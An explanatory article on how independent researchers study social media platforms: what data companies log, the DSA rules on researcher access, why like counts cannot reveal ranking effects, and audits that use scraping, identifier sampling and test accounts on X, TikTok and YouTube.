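# Researcher access to platform data: what independent scientists can see and which access rules have been proposed

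## What platforms record and what outsiders can see

Researcher access to platform data is the ability of outsiders to obtain and study the records an online service keeps about its content and users. The term mainly covers social media, but also search engines, video sites and online shops. Most people who want access are academics, though journalists and civil-society groups ask too. Typical questions are how many people saw a false claim before an election, or whether a feed shows dieting videos to teenagers who never searched for them. A company can often answer such questions from its own logs, while outsiders usually have to work from public posts and the counts beneath them.

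Exposure data record which items a service showed to which users, when and in what position. Engagement data record what users did with an item, such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and viewing time.

Researchers collect either kind of data in several ways. An API (application programming interface) lets a program request data from a service in a fixed format, so a researcher can request every public post containing a certain word and receive the results as rows in a file. Some companies run a research interface, an API or search tool that they open to approved researchers on their own terms. Scraping means collecting data automatically from the pages or app traffic that a service sends to its users. In a data donation, users give researchers a copy of their own platform data or let software record what they do.

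### One post through a ranked feed

Most large feeds use a ranking system, the software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order. Outsiders can see X's system most clearly, because the company, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, first in 2023 and then in further releases. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version, which has roughly 615,000 lines of code.

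When a user opens the app, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers through about 35 separate sources. Meta (2023) has described one method of finding posts from strangers for Instagram's Explore page. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each item. Training moves a user's list close to the lists of items the user tends to engage with, and the nearest items become candidates. On X, filters then drop duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. The company does not share any record it keeps of this stage. A user who never sees a friend's post cannot tell whether it ranked too low or was never ranked.

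Next the system predicts how the user would react to each candidate post. The 2025 model produced 15 probabilities per post, including those of a like, a reply and a repost. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the version X released in January 2026 draws on the user's history of likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes, and also predicts negative reactions such as muting the author or reporting the post.

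The system then combines the predictions into one number. If p₁ is the probability of the first reaction and w₁ the weight that the company attaches to it, the base score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

and posts with higher scores tend to appear higher up. The weights express what the company wants from its users. In 2023 a published file gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply. In the 2025 code all 30 weights stood at zero, with the working values stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X published weights in August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records that the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0, which means that a 10% chance of a reply now adds 0.5 to a post's score where it used to add 1.35. Multipliers follow.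 With the default settings of the 2025 code, a reply written by a stranger kept only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its base score.

Anyone can now read those weights, but the company keeps the probabilities for a given user and post. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the company runs the published code.

The system mixes the top posts with advertisements and account suggestions and sends the result to the user's phone, which creates exposure data. The user sees one screen, and the public may see a running total of views. The company can record each time an item is shown, and large platforms typically also log how long a post stays in view.

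Finally, the service logs the user's response. *Platform Datasets* (Motyl, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up sample of such a log, in which each row holds a user number, a session number, the type of event, a post number and a time. User 12 views post 93 at 00:20:15 and likes it five seconds later. The system uses rows like these to make its next predictions, and engineers use them to train later models. Platforms may not keep the rows for long. The sample log has a retention period of 30 days, and a query for older rows would fail.

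### Who can see which record

The table below shows the usual position on large services, though details vary. "On request" means that, under the EU Digital Services Act (DSA), a national authority can approve a researcher for one project and then require a platform to hand over non-public data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these requests are for research on systemic risks in the EU, the law's term for broad harms such as effects on elections or minors. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the internet and society, interprets the provision as covering personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation. The authorities had approved no such requests by mid-September 2026, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services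 Act*, 2026).

| Record | Everyone | The user concerned | Approved researchers | Only the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Yes, while they stay online | Yes | Yes, through research interfaces | Removed posts, where it keeps them |
| Candidates for a feed | No | No | On request | The full list and what the filters dropped |
| Predicted reactions and scores | No, though X has published weights | No | On request | Probabilities for each user and post |
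| Exposure data | View totals on some services | Own screen; partial histories in some data downloads | View totals; more on request | Each showing, with time, position and seconds in view |
| Engagement data | Totals of likes, shares and comments | Own likes, comments and searches | Much the same totals; more on request | Clicks, scrolling and time spent, user by user |
| Moderation decisions | Summary statistics; an EU database of decisions | Notice of a decision against own post | The public material; more on request | User reports and reviewers' notes |
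| Internal labels | Rarely | A few, in a tool X began testing in August 2026 | A few flags; more on request | Classifier scores and the rules behind them |
| User profiles | Only what the user makes public | Part, through settings and data downloads | On request | Guesses about age, income, politics and the like |
| Advertising data | Ad archives | A short explanation of why an ad appeared | The archives; more on request | Bids, and which user saw which ad |
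| A/B tests | Only what the company chooses to publish | No | Rarely, in joint studies; otherwise on request | Design, groups and results |

Two of the public entries exist in their present form because of the DSA. The law requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable archive of advertisements, showing who paid, how long the ad ran and the main criteria for targeting it. It also requires platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public EU database. That database does not contain the posts, so a researcher can count removals for hate speech but cannot judge from it whether the removed posts were hateful. The advertising archives have had problems too, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly over its advertising archive.

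### Labels, profiles and tests inside the company

Motyl and colleagues wrote their account for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on safety and content quality inside platforms. They sort the data that platforms hold into six kinds: what users provide, what the app collects from their devices, what users do, what other people do to them (such as blocking them or ignoring their friend requests), what the company infers about them, and what it buys or gathers from elsewhere, which can include credit score ranges and records of political donations.

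Platforms' inferences about their users are the hardest part of the data to picture from outside. Motyl and colleagues give the example of an account that claims to be in one country. The company can compare that claim with the phone's GPS position, the internet provider, the time zone in which the account is active and the idioms in its posts, then compute a score for how likely the claim is to be false. Advertisers benefit from knowing where a user really is. The score also helps catch foreign groups posing as local voters, and the company may send a high-scoring account to a human reviewer or limit how often it can post. A researcher studying foreign influence would want this score, but the research interfaces they examined do not supply it.

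Motyl and colleagues could not publish a large platform's database, so they used Mastodon, a small open-source network, as a stand-in. Mastodon's production database has more than 75 tables even though its developers try to collect little. The researchers argue that any record found there almost certainly exists at a giant advertising company too. That inference is sound for blocks, follows and user reports, but it doesn't cover classifier scores, which Mastodon lacks. For those, readers have to trust the researchers' knowledge of the industry. The researchers then checked which of 35 disinformation measures, proposed for monitoring an EU code of practice, could be calculated from the available data. Mastodon's data, with its event log switched on, would support 25 of them, while TikTok's research interface supported four.

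Anyone with access to a platform's event log can draw a random sample of views, rather than posts, with one short database query. Human coders can then judge what share of the sampled views were of disinformation. Multiplying that share by the total number of views gives an estimate of how many times people saw disinformation on the service. Motyl and colleagues count the lack of such a sample among the main gaps in the companies' interfaces.

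Outsiders can sometimes infer from published code what a company could measure. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code could use Grok, xAI's language model, to label the political inclination of each post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as for metrics only, and they found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. The code could also log how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer received, which political scientists have spent years trying to approximate by other means. Both the labeling and the logging were off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X ever turned them on.

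Companies also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of a service and compare the results. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. Outside observation can't provide equally direct evidence. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes such tests as routine and typically undisclosed, with only a few selected academics ever admitted to one. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for the test records in the debate over the DSA's access rules. The tests also complicate outside measurement. X can give different experiment groups different ranking settings, so two people comparing their feeds may unknowingly be comparing two versions of the software.

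The fullest public evidence of what companies learn this way came from a leak. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, and The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that the press had taken the finding out of context. It said that on 11 of 12 problems in the same research, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both statements can be true, but they rest on teenagers' own accounts, which are weak evidence of cause. Outside scientists also could not reanalyse the individual answers.

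The documents about ranking are more informative because they describe changes whose results the company could measure. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020, its staff found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity did not fall. To repeat that study, an outsider would need control of the weight, records of what users saw before and after the change, and the company's classifier scores. Haugen, a critic of the company, chose which documents to copy, so they are not a representative sample of its research. They do establish that Facebook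 had studied effects of its own ranking that independent scientists could only investigate indirectly.

Researchers now have less access even to public data than they once did. From about 2010 many platforms opened APIs. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes Twitter's as free and open to all users, with a later track that gave academics more. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data, Facebook sharply restricted its main API. Twitter ended free academic access in 2023, soon after Musk bought it, and the paid replacement cost from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million. Reddit introduced similar limits. Mimizuka and colleagues attribute part of the change to AI, because companies that train language models had made users' posts more valuable. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle,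 its tool for tracking public posts. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) lists this closure and the loss of Twitter's API among the causes of the present shortage. In the EU, however, the DSA has since 2023 required the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data, although the platforms themselves still screen the applicants.

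## Why public posts and like counts cannot show what ranking does

Before Meta closed CrowdTangle, researchers could use it to look up how many likes, shares and comments a public Facebook post had drawn, but not how many times Facebook had shown the post or to how many people. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook posts around the US Capitol riot, therefore had to omit both figures. Much research on social media relies on counts of likes, shares and comments, but researchers can learn very little about ranking from them without adding strong assumptions.

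### The missing denominator

The number of likes, shares or comments on a post is a product of two things:

engagements = number of times shown × probability of engaging when shown

An outsider who knows only the left-hand side cannot work out either term on the right, because many pairs of numbers give the same product. For example, a charity's appeal and a celebrity's insult could each collect 1,000 likes from different pairs of numbers.

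| | Charity's appeal | Celebrity's insult |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times the ranked feed showed it | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of a like per showing | 10% | 0.5% |
| Times a chronological feed would have shown it | 20,000 | 50,000 |

People who see the appeal are 20 times as likely to click like as people who see the insult, and ranking halved how often the appeal was shown while quadrupling how often the insult was. Someone with only the first row would wrongly conclude that viewers like the two posts equally and that the ranking system treated them alike.

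Dividing likes by views would only roughly correct the first mistake, because ranking sends posts to the users most likely to respond, so the 10% partly reflects who saw the post. To correct the second mistake, a researcher would also need the last row, which no public counter shows.

YouTube displays view counts, so researchers can compare views with likes there. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (2026) compared them for videos about the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. A video with twice the views of another had on average only about 78% more likes and 53% more comments. The relationship also differed by candidate. At equal views, videos mentioning one candidate, Ishimaru, had roughly 34% to 39% fewer likes, depending on how the study defined a clip and treated hidden likes. Ranking candidates by likes would therefore have understated how often people watched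 videos mentioning him.

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose used CrowdTangle to post regular lists of the ten Facebook posts with the most engagement, and right-wing authors and outlets dominated the lists. Facebook objected that a fair list would count how many people saw each post. Only Facebook's staff had that number, as Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* pointed out.

Facebook released a week of reach data in November 2020. Schultz, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020) that "engagement does not predict reach" and that political content made up about 6% of what Americans saw. Axios reported in *Facebook says 6% of the content its users see is political* (2020) that the Pages that reached the most people included The Dodo, an animal site, and the magician Rick Lax, with Donald Trump and Fox News further down. Schultz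 was defending his employer, and outsiders could not check the lists, but the objection to Roose's method was sound. A Nieman Lab writer examined 173 people's feeds and got a ranking of publishers somewhere between Facebook's and Roose's, but called the sample far too small to settle the matter.

The same gap affects comparisons between groups of users. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 10 million retweets of members of Congress from 2009 to 2019 and found that liberals retweeted statements on a broader range of issues than conservatives did. Liberals may be more willing to share unfamiliar topics, or Twitter may have shown them a wider range of topics, and the retweets could look the same in either case.

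Some researchers try to fill the gap with a model. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses retweets from the Italian political debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022 to estimate what users saw. The model assumes that people who retweeted more last month see more posts this month, and that the feed favours accounts popular with similar users. It described each month's retweets better than a copy of the previous month's did, except in March 2020, when Covid-19 spread widely in Italy. This tests how well the model describes retweeting, but the researchers had no record of views against which to test its estimates of exposure. A different split between exposure and willingness to share might have fitted the retweets about as well.

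Even researchers who run their own experiment can lack the view counts they need to calculate engagement rates. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports raw counts of engagements instead of the rates it had promised, because a software fault prevented reliable recording of views on Facebook before September.

### Separating ranking from users' choices

X shows view counts beside posts, but these do not reveal what its ranking system does. Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, looked for a sudden change in the views of Elon Musk's posts during 2024 and found one around July 13. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, or about 6.4 million per post beyond the change for other prominent accounts.

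The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that X changed its ranking in its owner's favour, but the data can't confirm it. July 13 was also the day of an assassination attempt on Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards, which gave millions of people a new reason to read Musk's posts. Comparing Musk with other accounts removes changes that affected everyone on X, but it can't remove a surge of interest in Musk.

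Statisticians call this problem confounding: two possible causes move together, so researchers cannot tell from the data which one produced the result. It is common in ordinary feeds. If a user's feed is full of posts from one party, the user may have followed that party's politicians, or the ranking system may have promoted the posts. Researchers cannot tell which from the user's past likes, because the user could only like posts that earlier rankings had shown them.

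To ask what ranking does, one has to say compared with what. Call the two rules A and B, for example X's ranked feed and a chronological one, and pick an outcome Y, such as the number of political posts a user sees in a day. Each user has two possible outcomes, Y(A) under the first rule and Y(B) under the second. The effect of using rule A rather than rule B is

effect = average of Y(A) − average of Y(B)

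with both averages taken over the same users. Nobody can observe this directly, since a user has only one feed at a time. The obvious substitute is to compare people who use the ranked feed with people who have switched it off, and it can fail badly.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, half of them keen on politics. Keen users would see 30 political posts a day on the ranked feed and 40 on the chronological feed. Casual users would see 10 and 20. Ranking therefore reduces the number of political posts each user sees by ten a day. If users can choose their feed, and 400 keen users but only 100 casual ones choose the ranked feed, its users see an average of 26 political posts a day, while users of the chronological feed see 24. An observer comparing these averages would conclude that ranking adds two political posts a day.

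Assigning each user to a feed by coin toss, as the companies do in their A/B tests, avoids this problem. Each feed then gets about 250 keen and 250 casual users, the averages come out near 20 and 30, and the difference is close to the true effect of minus ten. Randomisation works because the coin toss is unrelated to anything about the user, including traits nobody thought to measure. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. Outsiders can randomise some things, such as the feed settings of volunteers, but only the company can randomise across the whole service.

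### Who saw it, and how often

Totals per post also don't show whether the same people saw several of the posts. Imagine an account that publishes ten videos about extreme dieting, each of which 1,000 people see once. The viewers could be 10,000 different people who each saw one video, or the same 1,000 people, all of them 14-year-old girls, who each saw all ten. In both cases, every video has 1,000 views and 1,000 separate viewers. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only with records that link views to users.

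The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) drew on a national panel of paid volunteers who shared their Facebook feeds. Facebook showed one panelist, a 58-year-old woman in New Mexico, articles from the right-wing site Newsmax 1,065 times in three months. Facebook's own quarterly report ranked websites by how many people had seen a link to them at least once, so it would have counted her once. When the journalists counted every showing instead, The Western Journal rose 196 places in the panel's ranking and The Daily Wire rose 135. A volunteer panel can't establish the true national order, but these results show that a ranking of sites can depend heavily on whether one counts viewers or views.

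Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) still ranks Facebook content by number of viewers. It lists youtube.com with 141.5 million US viewers in the second quarter of the year, but doesn't show how often each of them saw a link to it. The 20 most widely seen posts made up about 0.03% of all views in the US feed, and Meta notes that different people seldom see the same content. A list of top posts therefore leaves out nearly everything that Americans saw on Facebook.

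### Twitter's experiment with ranked and unranked feeds

Twitter once had the comparison group an outsider would need to measure what ranking does. When it introduced its ranked home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed, mainly to measure and improve the new system. Four years later, Twitter staff, with some academic co-authors, used that group to study politics. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* gives the group sizes as 11.6 million accounts without ranking and 46.5 million with it. Many of these accounts were dormant or automated, and nearly two million in the unranked group were active on a given day.

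The researchers took tweets by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each party and each day, they counted the users in each group who saw at least one of its tweets. Leaving out a small technical correction,

amplification = viewers in the ranked group ÷ (4 × viewers in the unranked group) − 1

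The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large as the unranked group. If 8,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the unranked group saw a party's tweets, the party's amplification was 100%, meaning its tweets reached twice the share of people in the ranked group.

Ranking raised the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, it raised the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom, the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. For individual politicians, amplification had no significant link with party. The party and individual results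 can both be true because politicians in the same party share followers, so a party's combined audience is smaller than the sum of its members' audiences.

No outsider could have run this experiment. It required randomly assigning existing accounts on the day the new feed launched and new accounts as people opened them, then withholding a commercially valuable product from 1% of users for years. It also required a record from each phone or browser of which tweets had appeared on screen. Volunteers recruited in 2020 could have switched to a chronological feed, but they would have been self-selected and would already have used ranked feeds for years. Outsiders also needed Twitter's permission to learn the result. Its policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper before submission, although the researchers report that none asked for changes.

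Random assignment did not fully separate the two groups, because people in the unranked group still saw tweets that friends with ranked feeds had found and passed on. Huszár and colleagues expect this made the measured differences too small. An experiment on a few users also can't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once. When Pisani and colleagues simulated a full switch to chronological feeds in Italy, the audiences of different political camps overlapped more, a result that comparisons of individual users are not designed to detect.

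The study also does not explain why the right gained more. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) simulated Twitter for 6,363 French accounts, with a feed ordered only by the predicted chance of a like or retweet. Averaged over all users, this feed showed tweets by far-right members of parliament about 70% more often than a chronological feed did. But far-left users got 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party, so the system mostly showed people politicians they agreed with. The measure that Twitter's staff used would have missed a 34% rise in the number of times far-left users saw one far-left party's tweets, and recorded only a 10% fall in the number of those users who saw any.

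A simulation can't establish what Twitter's real system did, but data donated by real users suggest the same result. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, ranking amplified far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants, though there were only 51 such participants and the margin of error ran from 5% to 43%. Twitter's staff had data on millions of users and could have split their own results by readers' politics, but they published averages for whole countries instead.

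### What outsiders have learned without the logs

Public data can still reveal the effect of a ranking change when the company makes the change on a known date and it is large enough to see from outside. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 7.9 billion reactions to posts by 40 US news organisations, covering years in which Meta announced several steps to show less news and politics. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. During that time the news organisations did not post less, and reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart and the NFL, went up. When Meta reversed its policy in early 2025, reactions to news began to recover.

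This is much better evidence than the jump in Musk's views. The policy changes were public, the comparison pages account for general changes in how people use Facebook, and a slow loss of interest in news does not easily explain the reversal. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers checked reactions against view counts, but the 78% fall is in reactions. By the exposure formula, showings fell by the same percentage only if people remained equally likely to react to the news they did see.

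*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) also treated changes to Facebook's feed as natural experiments, and its result depends on which outcome is measured. The political share of posts shifted immediately and stayed shifted, but the estimated change in the volume of political posts was under 1%. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) used coordinated campaigns on Twitter to study how appearing on the trending list affects a topic, without bots or help from the company. Researchers can do such studies only when a suitable event occurs, and platforms don't announce most changes to their ranking systems.

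Internal logs can show that a false claim was on someone's screen for four seconds, but not whether the person believed it or already knew it was false. Companies run surveys for this reason. Schultz notes that Facebook's ranking can use people's answers about whether a post was worth their time, and the leaked findings about Instagram also relied on teenagers' own answers.

Surveys can also detect effects that engagement data would misrepresent, because a log would count an angry reply to a tweet as engagement. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked Twitter users about tweets from the ranked feed and from a chronological baseline. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and made readers feel slightly worse about their political opponents, by about 0.17 standard deviations.

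A change in what people see does not reliably change what they think. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) randomly gave Twitter users one feed or the other and found clear differences in the news they saw, but little change in their opinion of the platform. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* summarises experiments during the 2020 US election that cut the amount of like-minded content in people's feeds without measurably changing their attitudes. An outsider with only the exposure records from such an experiment would see a large change in exposure and might assume that opinions had changed too.

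Harm is even harder to measure. With a complete log, a researcher could count the dieting videos each teenager saw. To find out whether the videos made anyone ill, the researcher would also need data on the teenagers' health and a comparison with similar teenagers whose feeds contained fewer such videos for reasons unrelated to their health.

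## Scraping and automated test accounts

Researchers who lack a platform's logs can record what the platform sends to ordinary users. After companies closed their free APIs, many researchers began scraping, usually without permission. Mimizuka and colleagues note that this raises legal and ethical difficulties.

The simplest scraper loads a web page as a browser would and copies out data such as the text of a post and its like count. It finds pages by following links from known accounts or by entering words into the site's search box. It tends to fail when the company redesigns the page. Using the search box also biases the sample, because platforms have commercial reasons to return popular items first. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) warn researchers not to assume that a keyword search returns every match.

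Other scrapers record the structured data that a service sends to a phone or browser when someone opens a feed. The phone or browser builds the screen from this data, which often includes more than the screen shows. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, counted 236 fields for one Instagram post. Recording the data as it arrives also preserves posts that users later delete.

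### Counting videos by guessing their addresses

Neither kind of scraper can tell a researcher how much it has missed. To find out, researchers have taken advantage of the way platforms number their items. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address, and a program can make up identifiers at random and check which of them lead to a video. The share of guesses that succeed is an estimate of the share of all possible identifiers that are in use, so

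estimated items = share of valid guesses × number of possible identifiers

In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman (2023) compares the method to drunk dialing. If an area code has 10 million possible phone numbers and one random call in 100 connects, about 100,000 of the numbers are in use.

YouTube has about 18.4 quintillion possible identifiers, according to TidBITS's *How Big Is YouTube?* (2024). For the original study, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, tested more than 18 trillion of them and found just over 10,000 videos. TechSpot gives the success rate as one in about 1.87 billion. Hence

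(1 ÷ 1.87 billion) × 18.4 quintillion ≈ 9.8 billion videos

With 10,000 successes, chance would rarely move this figure by more than about 2%. The data came from 2022, and by the end of 2023 Zuckerman's estimate had risen to 13.3 billion.

The researchers could not send 18 trillion separate requests, but YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, so they could test roughly 32,000 identifiers with a single search. They now use a faster method that takes only a few hours, because the search engine can also find a video from the part of its identifier before a hyphen. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods and got similar samples.

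Researchers can compare other datasets with a random sample to see how representative they are. A YouTube video with 150 views, for instance, is in the 68th percentile for the whole site, so a researcher whose keyword search returned only videos with thousands of views has studied an unusually popular set. *TubeCensus* (2026), a list of 106 million YouTube channels, uses totals estimated from random samples to calculate its coverage. Its channels hold an estimated 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos, or roughly 30% to 36% of those on the site.

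Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) went further in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* and tried to collect every TikTok post from set periods. Each post has an identifier of 64 binary digits. The first 32 record the second at which the user created the post, and the next ten record the millisecond. The remaining 22 could form about 4.2 million patterns, but the researchers inferred from 225,000 known posts that TikTok used only 504. They requested all 504 for every millisecond of one hour on April 10, 2024, about 1.8 billion addresses, and did the same for one minute of each hour across a full day. The work took five months. They estimated that they had covered more than 99% of posts, using a standard statistical method that infers how many patterns remain unseen from how many have appeared only once.

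Users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, and about 5.2 million were still available. The estimate for the whole day was 269 million. About 18% of the videos showed children, with a margin of error from 13% to 25%. TikTok's error messages showed that about 23% of all posts had been deleted, another 23% were visible only to their owners, and 7% were under review. TikTok reports removing only about 1% of posts, so Steel and colleagues conclude that users made most of the deletions themselves.

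These random samples let researchers estimate what share of all posts has a given trait, but they poorly represent what people watch. More than half of the sampled TikTok posts had no comments. Weighting each video by its view count doesn't fully correct for this, because viral videos account for a large share of views and a sample of 10,000 would miss most of them. Even a complete collection of posts would not show which users viewed them.

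### A test-account audit of TikTok

To observe ranking directly, a researcher needs an account that the platform ranks content for. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes test accounts as the most popular method of auditing platforms, since researchers control everything the accounts do and don't have to pay participants.

The largest recent example is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, Nature, 2026). Every week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers opened 21 new accounts. Nine posed as Democrats, nine as Republicans and three as people with no interest in politics. The researchers used false GPS positions and rerouted internet connections to make the partisan accounts appear to be in New York, Texas and Georgia, and the neutral ones in Georgia.

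On its first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favourable to its party. For the next six days, it watched the videos TikTok's For You feed recommended, ten at a time, pausing for an hour between batches to avoid bot detection. The neutral accounts skipped the first day's training. Together, the accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos.

The researchers then used transcripts and a vote among three language models to classify whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Only 23% of the distinct videos had transcripts, though a sample of those without had a similar partisan mix. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and compared the two groups over equal numbers of videos.

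Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side, and most of that difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. The rate of anti-Democratic videos on Democratic accounts was 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts. The rates of videos praising the other party were almost equal.

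The researchers tested whether Republican videos were recommended more because they were more popular. They built 48 models in which public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts decided the recommendations, and none of these measures explained the gap. But TikTok can also use signals that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the researchers calculated that a hidden signal would have to differ between the parties by 98 times as much as likes did to explain the gap. This does not rule out a hidden signal, because 98 times a small difference may not be large.

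The researchers acknowledge in Springer Nature Communities' *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that the training videos were not perfectly matched either. In the 2025 version, they called the result a Republican bias in TikTok's algorithm. In Nature, they write that their data cannot determine whether the cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. The later wording is right, because the study is good evidence that TikTok treated the two sets of accounts differently but much weaker evidence about why.

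### X before the German election

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) used only two test accounts. Both followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. A program saved the first 35 posts of the accounts' feeds every half hour for four weeks in January 2025. The researchers also collected the posts of 436 German politicians and compared each party's share of those posts with its share of politicians' appearances in the For You feed.

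| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in the feed | Accounts followed, out of those studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 8 of 67 |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7 of 13 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 9 of 72 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 8 of 89 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | 9 of 71 |

As the last column shows, the test accounts followed more than half of the BSW accounts in the study but fewer than one in ten of the Green ones, so even a chronological feed would probably have over-represented the BSW. Uneven following cannot easily explain the contrast between the AfD and the SPD, since the test accounts followed similar shares of both parties' accounts.

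AfD posts attracted more likes and reposts, and engagement with them roughly doubled after Elon Musk began endorsing the party in December 2024. When Prama and colleagues adjusted for engagement and for whether the test accounts followed the author, posts by the AfD, the BSW and the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party, still appeared more often than expected. However, their model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, and 6% when party was left out. Likes are also an imperfect control because they depend partly on earlier ranking.

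The two accounts received nearly identical feeds, which suggests the result was not a fluke of one account. The similarity also means the study describes a single hypothetical user, who follows politicians from the far left to the far right in equal numbers, and few Germans use X that way.

### How scripted accounts differ from people

The same difficulty affects every audit of this kind, because scripted accounts don't behave like people. People don't watch 400 party videos in a day and then watch whatever comes next. A Democrat who swiped past the attacks on Democrats would have given TikTok information about their preferences that the scripted accounts did not. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* gives the example of test accounts that build a viewing history by watching only misinformation.

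Researchers can check whether a test account's training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on partisan channels, then examined about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether they reflected the intended leaning. TikTok plays videos automatically, and watching them would have trained the accounts further, so the study collected the recommendations without playing them. This kind of check confirms that the training affected the feed, but it can't establish that the feed resembles a real person's.

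A better approach is to base the accounts' behavior on that of real people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this for YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their accounts first replayed the viewing histories of actual users. Some then continued with what the user had watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the users they imitated, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers.

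This result makes simpler audits harder to interpret. An account trained on partisan videos will usually be recommended more of them, which can look as if the platform is pushing users towards extremes. The comparison with real histories suggests that many heavy partisan viewers on YouTube were choosing such videos themselves. The comparison covers only YouTube after its 2019 changes to recommendations, and other services may work differently.

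Researchers can also collect results from real users instead of test accounts, as *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* did for election misinformation on YouTube. The study gave up some control over what the accounts did, but it measured search results and recommendations that people actually received. Test accounts can show how a system responds to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how many users behave that way, which a researcher would need to know to estimate how many people are affected.

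### Blocking, and the arguments over it

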